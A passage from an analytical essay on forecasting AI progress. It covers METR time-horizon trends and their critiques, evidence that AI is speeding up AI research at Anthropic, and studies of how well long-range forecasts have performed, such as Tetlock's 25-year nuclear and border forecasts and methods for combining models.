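Other forecasters expect the doublings to get shorter. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, and some versions of its forecasting model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. One reason the project gave was that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. The other was that a system that could do anything a person can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so the time horizon would have to become infinite at some point.

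If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

| Doublings | Constant four months | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 40 months |

Like von Foerster's population curve, this curve therefore reaches infinity in a finite time, here 40 months, whatever the starting point. If the horizon today were one minute instead of ten hours and the next doubling still took four months, the date would be the same. In 2025 the blogger titotal criticized the forecast partly on these grounds. He argued that the assumption of shrinking doublings produced most of the result, that the model had little evidence for it, and that the curve fitted METR's earlier data badly. The forecasters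 accepted some of his corrections and revised the model, but still thought that progress would probably accelerate.

Titotal's objection seems right about the evidence. With an error of 10% or 20% in each horizon, a few years of data can't show whether each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. The claim about skills could still be true, but it is about how hard long projects are, which nobody has tested on AI systems because the tests stop at 30 hours. The AI Futures Project's later revisions also moved away from the original curve. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads that curve as implying horizons of several months by late 2026 and more than a year by the end of 2027.

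### What a doubling is worth

These extrapolations treat every doubling as equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 AI systems, then plotting it against the time the task takes people. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the line to bend and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than one that takes two minutes.

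A system near the bottom of the flat stretch therefore needs only a small improvement to cross it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The new curve was also better than the old one at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting. Its predictions were better mainly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the methods nearly agree.

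When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to time, and rescaled it to METR's units, the points fell almost exactly on METR's horizons. METR's straight line therefore describes the growth of ability well. Converting ability into hours is the doubtful step, because nobody knows how difficulty rises between 30 hours and a working year. A modest improvement would carry a system from tasks of a week to tasks of months if difficulty levels off again in that range, but might add only a few hours if difficulty rises steeply.

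Some forecasters now use the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of METR's tasks. The index stitches many benchmarks into a single scale. Newer, harder tests can be added to it, so it can keep rising after METR's tasks become too easy to measure progress. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task a system completes four times in five. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used this rule to convert Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the strongest systems could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

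This method reduces the problem of saturation but doesn't remove it. Forecasters based the rule of thumb on systems whose horizons METR could measure, so applying it above 16 hours means extrapolating beyond that data. If the relation between ability and task length changed, this conversion would become inaccurate too.

### Half the time or four times in five

An employer would rarely accept an assistant that failed at half its tasks, and the horizon is much shorter at 80% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's original task set, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two values determine a logistic curve, from which we can read the success rates for other task lengths.

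| Chance of success | Task length for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours |

The first and last rows are extrapolations and shouldn't be taken literally. The suite has no 52-hour tasks, and an automatic scorer that is wrong once in a hundred times would ruin any measurement of 99% success. But the curve shows that success falls gradually with task length. Each doubling reduces the odds of success by only a third, so a small change in the required success rate makes a large difference to the horizon.

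For this system, the 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. If that gap stays constant, the 80% horizon will reach any given length 10 months after the 50% horizon does at the fastest doubling time, and 22 months after at the slowest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* accepts that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, but argues that the shorter one is a better guide to the scale of progress. It also argues that METR's data on how long tasks take humans come from a small and biased sample.

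### From test tasks to real work

METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work. Each has complete instructions and a program that can check the answer, while real work often involves other people and goals that nobody has fully specified. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. The agents' results also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole, not just whether it passed an automatic test. Code can pass every test and still be too badly written for a company to use.

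The relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI may not hold outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on questions about videos, where the time people needed did not predict well whether an AI would succeed. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. AI systems may be improving at these tasks too, but their progress can't be expressed as a time horizon if long tasks aren't reliably harder than short ones.

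Until 2026 nobody outside the AI companies could compare METR's horizons with everyday use. In September OpenAI published monthly success rates for its systems on real research tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for one period, and OpenAI updated its own in November. Naam uses these data to calculate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the AI used.

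Horizons estimated from the capabilities index were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Part of this difference comes from how METR measures human time. The programmers it pays are skilled but often new to the problem, and an expert in the field might need only a tenth of the time. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own projects, so a task that takes one of them 16 minutes might count as 160 minutes on METR's scale. That would leave a roughly three- to fourfold gap, which messier tasks could plausibly explain.

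A constant gap would only add a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly than either the extended METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If this continues, a forecaster can't correct the benchmark trend just by adding a fixed delay.

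The record covers only four months, and the figures come from two companies that decide what to measure. People also tend to give a better assistant harder work. If researchers at OpenAI now give AI 20-minute tasks that they would once have done themselves, the success rate for 20-minute tasks could stay the same while the systems improve. METR avoids this problem by giving every system the same tasks, so its horizons are better evidence than Naam's comparison that AI is improving. Naam's comparison is better evidence of how much work AI can take over.

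### AI that speeds up AI research

Any of these curves could bend upward if AI systems help build their successors. In the growth models of economists such as Kremer, this kind of feedback loop turns exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. Evidence about the loop in AI has been hard to collect because most of the research happens inside companies.

One approach is to time software developers with and without AI. METR (2026) found that such experiments had become harder to run, partly because developers who expected AI to help them a great deal were less willing to take part or to submit the tasks where it would help most. METR therefore thinks its measured speed-up is probably a lower bound. Surveys may instead overstate the speed-up. In a May 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk,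 because of its small sample and its framing, and because people have difficulty estimating their own gains.

Another approach is to count output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to this figure and concluded that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher could produce. Others at METR disagree, and his assumption about the code is a strong one, since AI systems can easily write more lines than a task needs.

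METR's most direct evidence came from an investigation inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR interviewed staff and had access to internal surveys, test results for unreleased models, and data on training and computing power. It published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

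This estimate is based on the growth of Anthropic's internal capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, the index would be rising about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

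In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is much higher than the estimate for the company. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but the two figures needn't conflict. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work together takes half as long. This is the bottleneck argument that Aghion, Jones and Jones made about the economy, applied to a single firm. However fast that 55% becomes, the remaining 45% limits the total gain to a factor of 2.2.

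So the future of the speed-up depends on whether AI can take over the rest. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists them and that few of its contributions are fully autonomous, though METR saw signs that this might soon change. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it said it wasn't confident in the result.

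Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from a report of about 100 pages, and extracts published by the newsletter thezvi show that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

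METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August, along with a private version. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

There are several reasons to doubt that the speed-up will last or grow. METR notes that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. This is compatible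 with METR's finding about training compute if the extra money went into staff, data or experiments, but it would mean that AI was responsible for less of the acceleration.

Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability and found that progress accelerated on three of them around the time developers began training models to reason at length. The timing suggests that the new training method caused the acceleration, at least at first. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers haven't focused on that kind of task in their recent training, and the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so a small change could have gone unnoticed.

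If AI has doubled the pace of research and the effect then stays the same, the trend in time horizons becomes steeper but is still a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Ten doublings of the time horizon that would have taken 40 months, at four months each, take 20 months instead. A feedback loop would bend the line upward, which requires each generation of AI to speed up research by more than the last one did. A year of data from one company can show that the slope has changed, but it is too short to show whether the slope is still rising.

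## How well long-range forecasts have done

One way to judge a date forecast from a trend in AI's abilities is to check how similar forecasts have turned out. Very few studies have scored forecasts made ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for such studies to learn how far Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts when making grants. He found it difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises.

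### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't state what accuracy would count as reliable. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have over a million people in 2000. A study that Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the number of such cities, but neither had figures for 2000.

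Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has a good record if they gave each one a 50% chance and a poor record if they gave each one 90%.

Even a correct forecast may show no skill, because some things are easy to predict. We can test for this by comparing the forecast with one from a simple method. In 1980, forecasters expected the world's population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The United Nations estimate for 2000 is about 6.2 billion. Extending the trend from 1960 to 1975 would have given 6.9 billion if the growth rate stayed the same, or 5.9 billion if the number of people added each year stayed the same. The forecasters beat both methods, but one success could be luck, and most old forecasts can't be compared in this way.

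Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the better known of Tetlock's projects, were about events only one to six months away. In an older project, he had asked experts about events up to 25 years away, but almost none of the long-range forecasts could be checked when he published the results in 2005. He later wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky guess.

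### Nuclear weapons and borders

All the 25-year questions could be scored by 2022. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters had given the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. Some forecasters were experts on the subject, and the others were educated generalists.

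The table gives average Brier scores, the squared gaps between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. The "no change" column shows the score from giving every event a probability of zero. The base-rate column shows the score from giving every event a probability equal to the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question | Years ahead | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
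|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell on both subjects as the forecasts looked further ahead, but both groups still beat the base rate at 25 years. On nuclear weapons, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The non-experts' averages were 52% and 13%. A companion paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), finds that the experts' advantage on nuclear weapons holds regardless of how high a probability must be to count as a warning. Expertise made no difference to the forecasts about borders.

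Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts forecast nuclear proliferation better than border changes because the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood science, while the causes of border changes don't. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. In a comment on *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a LessWrong discussion of Muehlhauser's review, a reader complained that people keep asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible in general. The difference between forecasts of proliferation and of border changes supports that complaint.

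The evidence is thin. All the successes on nuclear weapons come from three countries, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions about things that change slowly and have known causes, such as the list of nuclear powers, which has changed much more slowly than AI. They acknowledge that easy questions and a calm period of history may explain much of the accuracy they found.

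Most of the forecasters who gave an event a probability of 10% or more over five years raised it too little for longer periods. An event with a 10% chance in each five-year period has a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Experts on nuclear weapons came closest to the correct figures.

One event could have reversed the result. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 5% that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If somebody had, the experts would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). Similarly, forecasters who give a low probability to transformative AI will have the better record every year until it arrives.

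### Forecasts about AI

Nobody can score forecasts of transformative AI yet, but some forecasts of AI's test results have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored questions from its 2022 tournament that resolved by 2025. One was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The tournament's experts gave this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, gave it 2.3%. Systems from two companies reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts. In 2026 it judged from recent benchmark results that the panel's median member was substantially underestimating progress.

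Other forecasts have expected progress too soon. The AI Futures Project found that events had moved more slowly than its *AI 2027* scenario. In late 2025, the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND. Language models drafted most of the review, and people checked it. During the same period as Kokotajlo's revision, METR measured a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 that was above METR's exponential trend.

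Over a longer period, forecasts have moved earlier. The median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many. Forecasts from models based on computing power and from surveys of researchers also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between independent methods makes the evidence stronger. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the updated version of Cotra's model, all the forecasters saw the same progress.

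The shift suggests that the 2020 forecasts were too late, but it doesn't show whether the 2026 forecasts are too. Extrapolating the shift would be a mistake. The Metaculus median moved about 37 years earlier in six years, and at that rate the forecast date would be the current date by early 2027. Forecasters who expect their estimate to be earlier next year already have a reason to change it now.

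### Too low on tests, too early on effects

Forecasters can underestimate AI's test results and still expect its effects too soon. Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of one hour. A forecaster expects the horizon to double every seven months and expects companies to hand over most of their programming to AI once it reaches 8 hours. That takes three doublings, or 21 months. In fact the horizon doubles every four months, but companies hand over the work only at 512 hours. That takes nine doublings, or 36 months. After 21 months the horizon is 38 hours, nearly five times what the forecaster expected, but the handover is still 15 months away.

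In this example, the error comes entirely from the threshold, but delays between a new ability and its effects can cause the same result. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first time a capability exists, its use in widely available products, and its measurable effects on society. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months, but user numbers don't show how much work has changed, and people can misjudge the effect on their own work. In a METR experiment with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason to measure effects directly.

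Survey forecasts vary greatly with the milestone researchers are asked about. In 2023 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap between the 2023 medians partly by the time companies need to put such machines to use, but elsewhere in their review they treat it as an effect of the wording of the questions. If the wording caused most of the gap, neither 2023 median is a reliable guide to what researchers believe.

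### Inside and outside views

Forecasters often distinguish the outside view, which is based on how often an outcome occurs in a reference class of similar cases, from the inside view, which is based on the causes at work in the particular case. They are often advised to start with the outside view and adjust it for what they know about the case.

On the nuclear questions, experts who adjusted for the causes at work in each country had about half the error of the base rate at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues think the answers to four questions might reproduce most of these experts' judgments: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, attacks or aid could make it give up.

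A forecaster taking the outside view must also choose which cases to count. Three of the world's roughly 200 countries declared themselves nuclear powers between 1988 and 2022, a rate of 1.5%. The rate over 25 years was 12% among the candidates that Tetlock and colleagues chose. They chose these candidates partly by looking for weapons programmes, so their base rate already included some inside knowledge.

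The choice of comparison is more controversial for transformative AI. Forecasters can compare it with ambitious research projects, as Davidson did, or with earlier changes in the growth of the world economy. Sceptics sometimes compare current forecasts with earlier forecasts about AI. In a 2015 analysis of 95 such predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. Predictions also tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when people made them.

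The failure of past AI forecasts is a good reason to distrust an expert's confidence, but it is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Until an event happens, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, whether the event is a year away or impossible. Forecasts of powered flight had just as bad a record in 1900. The Metaculus median has also departed from the old pattern, falling from 50 years ahead to about 7.

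Forecasters could choose among these comparisons more easily if each had a record of successful predictions. Without such records, they have to defend their choice with arguments about AI, which belong to the inside view.

### Combining models that disagree

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them. In the study of nuclear weapons and borders, a group's average forecast was more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, and averaging helped most with 25-year forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues also tried a more complex method that accounts for differences in what forecasters know. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two people each give a probability of 30%. If they have the same evidence, the combined forecast should stay at 30%. If each has a separate piece of evidence, combining both pieces with Bayes' rule gives 62%.

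The complex method was the most accurate at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialized knowledge helps over shorter periods, while disagreements about the distant future may be mostly noise. Models of AI progress use much of the same evidence, so their agreement shouldn't make a forecaster much more confident than any one of them would.

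Averaging dates can mislead. If one model's forecast for transformative AI is about 2030 and another's is about 2080, the average is 2055, which is unlikely under both models. Averaging the models' probabilities for each date, using weights as Draper recommended, is better. The last row of this invented example gives 20% of the weight to possibilities outside both models.

| Forecast | Transformative AI by 2035 | By 2060 |
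|---|---|---|
| Trend model | 70% | 95% |
| Base-rate model | 10% | 30% |
| Equal weights | 40% | 62.5% |
| With 20% for other possibilities | 37% | 60% |

The forecaster now gives a 40% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2060, compared with 5% under the trend model. Most of this increase comes from the disagreement between the two models. The last row also includes a guess, unsupported by data, that transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060 if both models are wrong. Leaving out this guess would mean being certain that one of the two models is right. Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that all her biological anchors were too low, and a similar allowance would have helped the oil forecasters of 1980.

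Equal weights aren't neutral either. If someone publishes two more versions of the trend model and the forecaster counts each separately, the probability for 2035 rises from 40% to 55% without any new evidence. Ideally the weights would depend on each model's record, but Sarma and colleagues find that the models don't have one. One team or person usually builds each influential model, and independent researchers have not systematically reproduced the results, checked the code for errors or tried other assumptions. There are few rival models, and no forecast of AGI has reached its target date. Sarma and colleagues also find no evidence on how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

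They rate trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates, as robust signals, and predictions of a specific year as weak ones. These ratings describe how consistent the signals are, and a consistent signal can still be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

### From short forecasts to long ones

Forecasts about AI's results next year will soon provide a large record of who predicts well. The nuclear study gives some reason to trust the best of these forecasters on longer-range questions, because the experts who predicted well at 10 years also did so at 25. But those experts were answering the same question over both periods. A person who predicts benchmark scores accurately may have no special knowledge of how companies and governments will respond to much more capable systems.

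Tetlock and colleagues tried to estimate accuracy beyond 25 years by fitting a curve to the Brier scores:

Brier score = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

Here *t* is the number of years ahead, and α and β are estimated from the scores. The curve starts at zero, since people know the present, and rises towards 1. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The curve implies that nuclear experts would still do better than that when forecasting 100 years ahead. For borders, both groups would reach 0.25 soon after 50 years.

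This is an extrapolation from scores at three distances, with the usual weaknesses. A curve of this form that passes through the nuclear experts' scores at 5 and 25 years gives about 0.11 at 100 years. Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the scores, and extending it gives about 0.21. The standard of 0.25 is also easy to meet, because someone who gave every country a zero chance scored 0.12 at 25 years. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the world will be about as predictable in the next century as it was from 1988 to 2022, which transformative AI would give us good reason to doubt.

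Selective use of examples makes long extrapolations look more reliable than they are. Muehlhauser notes that people who think long-range forecasting works cite a few forecasts that came true, while people who think it is impossible cite a few that failed. With trends, the successes are better known. For example, writers on technology mention Moore's law far more often than the cruising speed of airliners, which roughly tripled between the mid-1930s and the late 1950s. Had it kept tripling every 23 years, it would now be about 25,000 kilometres an hour, but ordinary airliners fly no faster than they did in the late 1950s. Even Farmer and Lafond's test on technology costs left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen.

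Moore's law also held partly because chip companies used it to plan their research and investment. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Forecasts of AI may likewise affect whether they come true, by attracting investment or prompting restrictions.

To reduce selection bias, forecasters have to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. Tetlock and colleagues propose that sceptics and optimists each choose questions they expect the other side to find difficult, and say in advance how much each possible result would change their minds. If they began now, the first 25-year results would arrive in the 2050s.
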